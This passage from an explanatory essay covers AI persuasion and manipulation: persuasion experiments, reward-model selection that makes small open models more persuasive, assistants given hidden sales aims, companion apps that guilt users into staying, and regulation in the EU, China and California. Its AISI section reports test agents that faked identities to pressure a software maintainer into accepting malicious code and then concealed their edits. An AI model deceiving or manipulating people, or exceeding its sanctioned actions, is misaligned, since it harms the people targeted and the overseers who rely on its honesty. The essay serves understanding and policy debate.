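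The argument first contrasts persuasion with weapons. A developer that doesn't want its model to help anyone make a dangerous virus can remove the relevant papers and manuals from the training data. These documents are a tiny part of that data, and a model trained without them can still write letters and correct homework. Anyone who later wanted the model to have that knowledge would have to supply it.

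Documents that teach persuasion are much harder to identify. They include advertisements and sales scripts, but also court judgments, sermons, restaurant reviews, novels and personal letters. A model trained on none of these would be very bad at most of the work people want it to do. Making it unpersuasive would also mean removing much of its factual knowledge, if the number of claims in a conversation matters as much as the debating experiments suggest.

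*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. It reports the experiment that Simon cites on conversations and single messages, which involved 19 language models, 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The researchers measured persuasion in the same way as in the later contest with debaters.

The researchers gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. The most successful, which told the model to provide facts and evidence, had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques from persuasion research did worse than that simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences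 and shares stories. Removing textbooks on psychological persuasion from the training data would therefore probably not have made these models much less persuasive.

The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers didn't vary the models' training data. Filtering that data might still make a model worse at particular kinds of manipulation, such as pretending to be in love with someone to borrow money, and we can't learn much about that from political arguments with strangers.

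### How a small open model caught up with GPT-4o

The same study tested whether post-training for persuasion could turn a weak persuader into a strong one. Having a reward model choose the replies worked best, and the broker could do the same.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o as the reward model, using 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade people and records of how far each person's rating had moved. The reward model learned to predict how much a person would change their mind, given the conversation up to a certain point.

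They then applied the reward model to new conversations. Whenever a participant sent a message, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies. The reward model scored each one, and the software sent the participant the highest-scoring draft.

Suppose a participant objects that 16-year-olds shouldn't vote because they don't pay tax. One draft might discuss fairness, another might express sympathy, and a third might point out that some 16-year-olds have jobs and pay tax. If direct answers to objections had persuaded people in the earlier conversations, the reward model would probably give the third draft the highest score. The participant would see only that reply, and the process would repeat with their next message.

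The researchers tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, the small model that had refused most of the extreme requests. It has eight billion parameters and can run on a good laptop. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model with an effect of 8.6 points.

The reward model only selected the best of the replies Llama had written, so the method didn't teach Llama any new facts or arguments. This also supports the claim that developers can't easily filter persuasion out, since the general-purpose model already had the ability to persuade.

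However, when Llama matched GPT-4o, its replies were chosen by a reward model that was a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. Someone who wanted to avoid OpenAI altogether would have to make a reward model from an open-weight model. The experiment didn't test this, but it will probably work, because the best open-weight models are now more capable than the GPT-4o of 2024.

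Such a person would also need thousands of conversations with known results. A political group might have to pay for them, as the researchers did, but a company that sells through a chatbot gets them free because it knows which customers bought something.

The study compared this method with other ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change to the model or its instructions | Added effect (points) |
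| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 compared with August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| Reward model choosing replies, closed models | 0.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |
| Further training on persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |

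The figure of 2.3 for open-weight models is lower than Llama-3.1-8B's gain because it also includes a model about 50 times larger. Closed models gained less from the reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the closed models' drafts may have been more alike, leaving less variety to select from. They also think the method could work better than it did in their experiment, where all the drafts for a reply followed the same persuasive strategy.

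Model size mattered less than many people had feared. The researchers estimated that 100 times as much computation would add 3.2 points, which is less than the difference between two versions of GPT-4o that they believed to be the same size. This is reassuring for people who worry that only the richest companies will have highly persuasive AI, but it also suggests that such AI could become widely available.

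Personalisation also had a small effect, never adding more than a point. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and reasons, and in some cases nine further facts such as age and political party. But a broker may know facts that bear directly on Ruth's decision, such as how much she has saved and which losses she has already suffered, so personalisation could matter more for her than it did in these political conversations.

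The more persuasive systems were usually less accurate. Across the study, 81% of the models' factual claims were mostly accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were mostly accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the accuracy rate of open-weight models by about 2 percentage points. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

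The false claims may have been a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. If that result holds more widely, a developer could train a model to be scrupulously accurate without making it much less persuasive. Accuracy would still matter, because the people the model persuaded would at least have heard true claims.

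The researchers also followed up with some participants a month after they talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. In the later contest with debaters, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. The two results are consistent with a gradual decline.

There is less evidence about newer open-weight models, and some of it concerns their willingness to persuade rather than their skill. In a five-week project completed in early 2026, Mutalib Begmuratov ran part of the Attempt to Persuade test on four open-weight models and found that they argued for conspiracy theories 85–100% of the time. He also found that the safety training of small models worked less well in Uzbek, a language with relatively little training data. Newer open-weight models should also be more skilful, because the study of 19 models found that more computation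 in training made open-weight models more persuasive. But this extrapolates from models that were current in early 2025.

### What happens after a developer publishes the weights

When Kowal's team reported its results, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could respond by changing the models they ran for users. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but it can't recall the old copies or make anyone switch.

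Safeguards inside the model don't solve this, because anyone who holds the weights can train them away. Doing so takes far less computation than building the model, although Kowal and colleagues note that the skill required may deter some would-be attackers. Monitoring after release, OpenAI's preferred safeguard against manipulation, isn't available for these models either.

For everyday manipulation, there may be no refusals to remove. Every model in the Attempt to Persuade test would argue for harmless claims, and "this fund is a good choice for your savings" looks like one. It becomes harmful only because of facts the model may not have, such as the fee and Ruth's needs. Selecting replies with a reward model also doesn't change the persuading model's weights. If researchers found a way to make refusals permanent, they would protect people from terrorist recruitment much better than they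 would protect Ruth from her broker.

### How long a lead lasts

A careful developer could keep its most persuasive models closed, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by a matter of months. That estimate is for general ability, so the gap in persuasion could be longer or shorter.

A leading developer's advantage comes partly from the computation it can afford and partly from post-training. If the makers of open-weight models had only a tenth as much computation, the estimates from the study of 19 models imply a disadvantage of about 1.6 points, which a reward model could more than make up. The lead from post-training could be larger. OpenAI made GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive in less than eight months, using methods that it hasn't published and that outsiders can't simply copy.

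Whether a manipulator's model is good enough to persuade people matters more to its targets than how far it lags behind the best model. With a reward model choosing its replies, Llama-3.1-8B had an effect of about 9 points in conversations that typically lasted nine minutes. Elite debaters averaged 8.3 points in the later experiments, over about 14 minutes. The issues and participants were different, so these figures don't prove that the small model would beat a debater, but they suggest that even a model well behind the best ones could be persuasive.

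### What restraint still achieves

The four claims are fairly well supported, although the one about small open-weight models depends on an experiment that used a closed model to choose the replies. The claims don't imply that restraint is pointless.

A delay of several months is too short for most legislatures to prepare, but a bank could use it to test whether its fraud warnings work against the latest models. If open-weight models follow closed ones, people can also use tests of today's best closed models to forecast what fraudsters will have next year, and prepare for it. This is a reason for OpenAI to measure persuasion before release, even if the company is right that monitoring does more to stop misuse of its own products.

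Restraint also protects the hundreds of millions of people who consult general-purpose chatbots, as long as the developers of those chatbots are careful. If Ruth asked one of these chatbots about the three funds and it answered honestly, she would be much better able to resist her broker's adviser, however persuasive it was. But lapses are more serious when so many people use a product, so a model as compliant as Gemini 3 Pro is more worrying in a popular product than on a hobbyist's laptop.

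Another reply, based on Simon's and Tadepalli's point about attention, is that manipulators lack listeners rather than skill. Hackenburg and colleagues also call this a critical bottleneck. Their participants could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid, but they continued for seven on average. This suggests they were in no great hurry to leave, although all of them had chosen to take part in paid research. Even if listeners are scarce, that doesn't protect Ruth, because she is already listening.

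Before deciding whether to release a model's weights, developers could also apply a reward model to it and measure its effect on volunteers, to estimate how persuasive it might become in other people's hands. They could then compare it with the open-weight models already available. A model that is only half a point more persuasive than its predecessors adds little danger, but if every developer reasons this way, ten such releases could add five points without any one decision looking reckless.

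It may be easier to withhold the tools for persuasion post-training than the models. Clinics and speakers of small languages benefit from open weights, but hardly any of them need a reward model for changing political opinions, or the thousands of scored conversations needed to train one. Researchers could share these only with people who have a good reason to study them. Companies that train models for customers, as OpenAI did for the study, could refuse to build such a reward model for anyone else.

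Leading developers have shown that they will delay a product when they consider the danger serious enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A similar decision about a highly persuasive model would keep it away from Ruth's broker for a while, but the broker could still steer her with an older model, a hidden instruction and its own sales records.

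## What if the company, or the AI system itself, is the manipulator?

A hidden instruction takes almost no effort to write, so Ruth's safety depends partly on who has a reason to write one. Her broker has a reason, and so do many other companies that make more money when a chatbot changes what people do. And in July 2026, British government testers found AI agents deceiving strangers even though nobody had told them to.

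### How companies profit from influence

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, make money from advertisements, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which bring in more when people stay longer. A shopping assistant makes money for its owner when people buy. A chatbot could also win its owner political favour, for instance by flattering a government that regulates the owner's other businesses.

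This doesn't have to lead to manipulation, since people also stay with an app because they like it and buy things because they need them. But the company earns the same either way, so its accounts won't show whether people were manipulated.

A company can end up manipulating its users without anyone there intending to. Suppose it tests two ways for its chatbot to say goodbye, each on 100,000 users, and keeps whichever leads to more minutes of chat. If the version that makes people feel guilty wins, the company will adopt it, even though its engineers may have looked only at a graph of minutes. Using a reward model trained on conversation length could have the same result without anyone comparing the two versions.

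### An assistant with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how an AI assistant's hidden aim affects people's choices. The researchers randomly assigned 233 people to make decisions about either purchases or emotional problems, and to use one of three AI assistants, all built on GPT-4o.

The purchases were a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and a website for buying clothes. For each one, participants read a description of a customer's needs and budget and saw four options without brand names. One option suited the customer. Of the others, one was expensive and had features the customer hadn't asked for, one was cheap but needed a costly subscription, and one looked like a scam, with a very low price and few or no reviews. The emotional problems were low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and criticism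 at work. For these, the best option was taking practical steps and seeking support, and the harmful ones were avoiding the problem, venting and self-blame.

Participants rated every option out of 10, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral assistant had instructions to help the user. The second had a secret target, always one of the harmful options. Under its instructions, it would earn 100 points if the user chose the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. The third had the same target and a list of 11 manipulative tactics, such as flattery and false urgency.

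| Assistant | Purchases: switched to a harmful option | Purchases: switched to the best option | Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | Emotional problems: switched to the best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives higher figures for harmful purchases with the first two assistants. The ones here come from its detailed results.)

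Users switched to a harmful purchase 61% of the time with the assistant that had a hidden aim and 28% of the time with the neutral one, so the hidden aim accounts for about 33 percentage points, which is a large effect. The hidden aim also nearly eliminated the benefit of having an assistant. Almost a third of the neutral assistant's users moved to the best purchase, but only about one in twenty did with the hidden-aim assistant.

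The list of tactics made almost no difference to these choices. This fits the earlier finding that simply telling a model to be persuasive worked better than giving it certain techniques from persuasion research. A dishonest broker therefore doesn't need expertise in psychology. But besides a one-line instruction, the researchers gave the second assistant the participant's personality test results and told it to work out the person's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses before replying. The neutral assistant also had the test results, so they can't explain the difference by themselves, though they may have helped the second assistant achieve its hidden aim.

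Most participants didn't seem to notice. Among those deciding on purchases, 87% of the people who talked to the second assistant described it as helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral one. Only 13% mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% for the assistant with the list of tactics, although that difference could be due to chance. The researchers hadn't asked about ulterior motives, so some people may have been suspicious without mentioning it.

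Nobody in this experiment spent their own money or had quarrelled with the friend in the scenario. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that a controlled setting with ready-made scenarios may not capture the complexity of real use. Ruth would probably look harder at a fund that would hold her savings than at an imaginary fitness tracker, though it is difficult to say how much harder. A real broker could also keep trying for weeks.

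### "Before you go"

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how six companion apps already on sale respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times with each app and sorted the replies by hand.

The companions replied manipulatively 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer if abandoned, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, never did this. It is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its charter, and it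 had no advertisements or paid extras at the time.

So a companion app can politely let people leave. Six apps are too few to show that the business model explains the difference, and the pattern isn't consistent. Chai carried advertisements but had the lowest rate of the other five. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour came from training, from the developers' instructions or from neither. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so some of the clinginess may come from how a user wrote a character, for example as a jealous boyfriend.

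To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. Each participant then said goodbye, received one of six replies, and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies or a plainer neutral one, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

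| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Suggestion that it is too soon to leave | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

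In the paper, manipulative goodbyes raised engagement by up to 14 times, but that multiple is large because people who received a neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing afterwards. The most effective reply kept people for only an extra 82 seconds.

Those seconds are worth more to the company than to the user. In three sets of conversations with other chatbots, between 12% and 23% included a goodbye. If an app had a million conversations a day, 15% of them with a goodbye, and the hint had as large an effect as in the experiment, it would add about 3,400 hours of use a day.

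Most participants who stayed didn't want to. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations, and in three-quarters of them the person had repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite, and one told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too". Curiosity explained why people stayed when the companion hinted that it had more to say, and anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five manipulative replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed.

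Customers would probably punish apps for some of these tactics, so competition could remove the crudest ones but leave the most effective one in place. People who read the plea or the arm-grabbing reply were far more inclined to quit the app. The hint kept people longest, and although they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, it didn't make them any more likely to quit.

A later experiment found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long attachment. But the participants were paid adults who each had a single conversation. De Freitas and colleagues list the effects of repeated exposure and the effects on teenagers among the questions still to be studied.

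### Owners with political aims, and firms for hire

A company that wanted to change its users' politics could use the same method as Ruth's broker. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things, such as baseball. Musk had made similar claims. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. The company then began publishing the instructions.

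If xAI's account is right, this wasn't the owner's decision. But the incident shows that one person with access to the instructions could change what a widely used chatbot told the public about politics. People noticed within hours because the replies were absurdly off topic. An owner who changed only the emphasis of answers to political questions would be much harder to catch.

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses "belief offloading" to mean leaving the work of forming and maintaining one's beliefs to an AI system. Most users rely on only a few chatbots, so an owner who changed one to manipulate its users could affect a great many people at the same time. The owner would also have their attention already. The paper doesn't document a case of an owner doing this.

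Firms that sell influence don't have that advantage. STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, ran one of the five operations in OpenAI's 2024 report on covert propaganda. It used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments, many about the war in Gaza, and posted them from fake accounts. Hardly anyone responded apart from other fake accounts.

Such a firm can stay in business without getting results. Clients who pay for a campaign can count the posts, but they can't easily tell whether the posts changed anyone's mind. AI makes the posts cheaper to produce, so the firm could profit while persuading nobody. If the firm learned to run conversations as persuasive as those in the experiments, and found people willing to have them, its campaigns would be much more dangerous.

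### Memory, warmth and agreement as settings on belief

The methods so far act on what the chatbot tells people. A company can also change how the chatbot behaves, by letting it remember earlier conversations, giving it a warmer manner or making it agree more often. *Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such features work like dials, controlling how much weight users give to what the chatbot says.

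Their account treats a chatbot's replies as testimony, like the word of a friend or an expert. How far the replies shift someone's belief depends on how much weight the person gives them relative to their existing view. For example, suppose Ruth rates the high-fee fund at 20 out of 100, the adviser's replies amount to a rating of 80, and her new rating is a weighted average of the two. If she gives her own view four times as much weight as the adviser's, she ends up at 32. If she gives them equal weight, the same replies move her to 50.

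Each feature could increase that weight. Memory lets the chatbot develop a theme from last week instead of starting from scratch. A stable personality makes it seem more reliable, and adopting the user's wording and point of view makes the user feel understood. None of this is evidence about the fund. If the proposal is right, a company could make its users easier to persuade on every subject without telling them anything false. This would be hard to detect by checking the chatbot's claims.

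Some experiments support parts of the proposal. Morrin and colleagues cite one in which longer answers made people more confident even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) varied the detail and confidence of a model's answers. Detailed answers with medium confidence were associated with the largest changes in belief, while highly confident answers were less likely to make people reverse their position. So pushing a trait such as confidence to its maximum may not have the greatest effect.

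The persuasion experiments described earlier give the proposal less support. In them, the number of factual claims seemed to matter more than enjoyment, and personalisation added little. But those were single conversations with strangers, and the proposal is mainly about people who talk to the same chatbot for weeks.

Morrin and colleagues, most of whom work in psychiatry, began with much more serious cases, in which people developed fixed false beliefs during long exchanges with a chatbot. They place these cases at the far end of a range that starts with slight changes in what seems plausible. They presume such delusions are rare, but nobody has done surveys to measure how rare. They also can't yet tell how often the chatbot contributes to the illness, because people who are already becoming unwell may use it more.

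The whole account is a hypothesis. *Characterizing the spiral* offers a related one, in which separate features of a chatbot combine to sustain delusional thinking. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on what the press calls "AI psychosis". Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users.

Researchers could test the milder end of the range directly. They could give volunteers the same assistant for several weeks, with its memory switched on for a random half, and have it make the same claims to everyone. If memory makes an assistant more persuasive, the group with memory on should change their minds more. Testing the effects of warmth and agreement would require separate groups.

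Users can already adjust some of these features. Several chatbots let users choose a personality, and Morrin and colleagues suggest that clinicians help patients pick settings that challenge them more. Ruth could change such settings on her own assistant, but probably not on her broker's.

### Agents that deceived strangers

In the cases above, somebody stood to gain from the manipulation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came across a different kind of case in July 2026 while testing how well AI agents could solve hacking challenges. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run programs and use websites. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks and let them download what they needed from the internet.

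According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one run in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single chain of events, so the one-in-five rate isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this again.

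In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a volunteer-run open-source software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also messaged other people to get them to run malicious code.

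The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused to approve it. A member of the public, also suspicious, opened it only in an isolated environment made for that purpose. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

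This was manipulation by every definition discussed earlier. The identities were false, and several apparent supporters can make a change look more trustworthy than one would. The agent easily got attention because maintainers read proposals from strangers as part of their work. Recruiters, journalists and customer service workers are just as easy to approach.

It is less clear that the agent was fully a rogue system. The testers gave it its final aim, solving the challenge, and it added only the deception. The report offers several explanations for this. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions implied that no permitted solution existed. But agents also used deception in runs with the correct instructions. The testers hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction.

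An ordinary business could create similar conditions by giving an agent a difficult target and few rules, since none of these explanations requires an AI system with a grudge or a political programme. If Ruth's broker told an agent to sign up 50 customers by Friday, the agent might invent satisfied customers to persuade her, even if the broker would have been horrified by the idea. Nobody has shown that today's agents would do this, but it would take no more ingenuity than the attempt on the maintainer did.

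### Do the tests apply to ordinary use?

AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the tests took place "under conditions that do not reflect ordinary use" (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). AISI agrees, and adds that there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

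This reply is strong for the malicious code, because the filters exist to detect that sort of thing and might well have stopped the attempt before the agent contacted anyone. It is weaker for the fake identities. There is no obvious reason why a filter that looks for hacking would flag an agent that invents supporters for a petition or a planning application. The models' own training against deception wasn't enough either, though it was still in place during the tests, as far as the published account shows.

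It is also unclear whether the agent recognised that the people were real, and the institute's analysis of this has so far been mixed. If the agent treated the maintainer as a character in an exercise, we can conclude less about how it would treat a customer. The maintainer would have been no better off, though, and an agent that can't reliably tell an exercise from the real world is a hazard for a different reason.

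The tests may be a better guide to open-weight models than to commercial products. Anyone who runs an altered open-weight model can remove its filters and give it full internet access and a difficult goal, which is roughly what the institute did. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so models about as capable as Mythos 5 could be available to download fairly soon. Their behaviour would depend on their training as well as their ability, so only further tests can show whether they would act in the same way.

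Developers could learn more about ordinary use by searching a sample of their agents' activity records for newly created identities and for repeated messages to people who had already refused something. They could then publish how often they found them. Even a very low rate would matter if agents were running millions of tasks a day. At one case in 100,000 tasks, a million tasks a day would mean ten people a day pressured by an agent that nobody had told to do so.

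The maintainer could read the proposed code and reject it without working out who sent it or why, an advantage many of those people would lack. Ruth can check a fund's fee if the broker publishes it, but she can't check how the fund will perform next year, so she has to rely much more on whoever is advising her.

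## What can law forbid, and whom can it reach?

Since Ruth can't check everything an adviser tells her, she might expect the law to stop it from manipulating her. The European Union has a general ban on harmful manipulation by AI systems, while China and some American states have narrower rules for chatbots that act as companions. The wording of the EU ban covers most of the manipulators described so far, but to enforce it a regulator would have to prove that serious harm was likely and then find somebody to punish.

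### The EU ban, element by element

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned marketing, supplying or using an AI system that influences people through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm (AI Act, Future of Life Institute online edition).

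The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They did not change the wording on manipulation.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how it reads that wording in its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted, when the guidelines were still a draft, that they aren't binding. A court could therefore disagree with them, but national regulators will probably start from them.

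**Subliminal techniques** influence people through something they don't consciously perceive, such as an image shown too briefly to notice. These techniques matter less for a chatbot that only writes text, but the Commission's examples include misdirection, which means drawing attention to one thing so that people overlook another. Ruth's adviser arguably does this when it dwells on the risks of two funds and skips the same risk in the third.

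**Purposefully manipulative techniques** are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. They typically exploit cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a model that learns manipulative techniques from its training data, or because reinforcement learning rewarded them. But the ban does not cover such behaviour if it is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions.

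**Deceptive techniques** present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. A language model's ordinary factual errors usually don't count as deceptive if the company has warned users about them, built in safeguards, and kept the model out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

The Commission's original proposal for the EU AI Act banned only subliminal techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Parliament pressed to add manipulative and deceptive ones. Without that change, the ban would have missed most of the ways a chatbot can manipulate people. It now also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist.

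**Material distortion** means substantially reducing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they do something they otherwise wouldn't. A regulator would normally consider the average member of the group the system targets, though it can consider a particular person if the manipulation is highly personalised. It doesn't have to wait until someone's behaviour has changed, because the Commission borrows the consumer-law principle that a likely effect is enough.

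**Significant harm** can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission suggests weighing how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects accumulate. Suppose Ruth, who lives in Dublin, invests €40,000 for 20 years. The best fund and the broker's favourite both grow by 5% a year before charges, but only the favourite has a charge, of one percentage point a year. She would end up with about €88,000 in the favourite, compared with €106,000 in the best fund. That is a serious loss for most people, but the broker could argue that expensive funds are legal and that nobody knows in advance which fund will do best.

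The Commission also says that advertising isn't manipulative in itself. Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it should be open about the AI system's objectives and leave people able to judge the information. The hidden instruction therefore counts against the broker, even if every figure the adviser quotes is correct.

### A companion that begs its user to stay

Suppose a woman tells her AI companion that she is going to bed, and it replies that it needs her and can't bear to be alone. In the companion-app experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a plea like this kept people chatting 26 seconds longer on average. Does the app break Article 5(1)(a)?

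A regulator could easily show that the company had put an AI system on the EU market. An app counts even if it is free and the company is based outside the EU.

The technique wouldn't be very hard to prove either. Investigators could open test accounts, say goodbye a few hundred times and count the pleas. The company might say that the model had developed this behavior by itself, but that would help only if the pleas were incidental and the company had taken precautions against them. Pleas that follow a third of all goodbyes are hard to call incidental. The company's own records could be even more useful, especially if they showed that it had tested two farewells and kept the one that held people longer. The regulator needs to prove only one kind of technique, so it could succeed without showing that the plea is deceptive, which would be harder because the woman knows she is talking to software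 and may not believe that it suffers.

Material distortion would be harder to prove. A randomised experiment can show that pleas make people stay, but the regulator must also show that the pleas substantially impaired people's ability to make an informed decision. The woman had all the information she needed. If she was like many participants in the experiment, she stayed because leaving abruptly felt rude. The regulator could argue that the app exploited her politeness and that she couldn't easily resist, but the company would point out that she had resisted within a minute.

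Significant harm would probably be the hardest element to prove. If a user said goodbye to the app twice a day and each plea to stay kept her there for another 26 seconds, she would lose about five hours a year, which few people would call significant harm. The regulator would need evidence of something worse, for example that the pleas had made users dependent on the app, made them lose sleep or drawn them away from their friends.

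In the European Commission's examples, the ban covers a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with a risk of suicide, but not one whose human-like design makes users more engaged but isn't likely to cause unhealthy attachment or other serious harm. The two apps could give users exactly the same replies, so a regulator couldn't tell from transcripts alone which kind it was dealing with.

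Unhappy people may use companions more, so finding that heavy users are unhappier than other people would not be enough to show that companions harm them. A better test would randomly assign volunteers to a companion that pleads with them to stay or one that lets them leave, then compare their sleep, loneliness and time with friends after several months. The company is best placed to run this test but has little reason to. If independent researchers ran it on a similar app, their results could help a regulator, because the ban requires only that significant harm be reasonably likely.

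The case would be easier if the user were 14. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A regulator using it doesn't have to show that the app impaired an informed decision, and the Commission recommends extra caution with children. But the ban still requires significant harm. Loneliness by itself isn't on the list of vulnerabilities, so a case involving a lonely 40-year-old would have to rely on the general ban.

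The EU's older consumer law might protect her better, because it prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices even when they don't cause significant harm. If the companion pleaded with her as she was about to cancel a paid subscription, a regulator would need to show only that the plea was likely to affect an average consumer's decision.

### Rules with less to prove

Article 50 of the AI Act, which is about transparency, also has no harm requirement. It contains four duties, and the Omnibus delayed only one of them, for older systems:

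| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect | Provider | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market before August |
| Tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
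| Label deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. Ruth's broker could be either or both. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, describes the duty to tell people about chatbots, and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the two dates for marking. The Commission published its final guidance on these duties on 20 July 2026, and breaking the duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*.

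Checking whether a chatbot identifies itself as an AI system is fairly simple. But Ruth can't tell from the notice "You are chatting with an AI adviser" whom the adviser works for or which fund it has been instructed to favour. Whether such notices make people harder to persuade is a separate question.

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, deal with companions more directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025 that required companion services to let users leave easily and to stop promptly when asked. The draft also required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and barred them from designing a service to make users dependent on it. The final rules may differ in detail. Under the draft's exit rule, a regulator could base its case on a chat log showing that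 the companion tried to keep a user who had said goodbye, without having to measure the user's loneliness.

California took a different approach in SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025. Operators of companion chatbots must make clear that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also suggest a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so they don't depend on a busy regulator. As signed, the law doesn't forbid chatbots from pleading with an adult who wants to leave. It also excludes chatbots used only for customer service, so it probably wouldn't cover Ruth's adviser.

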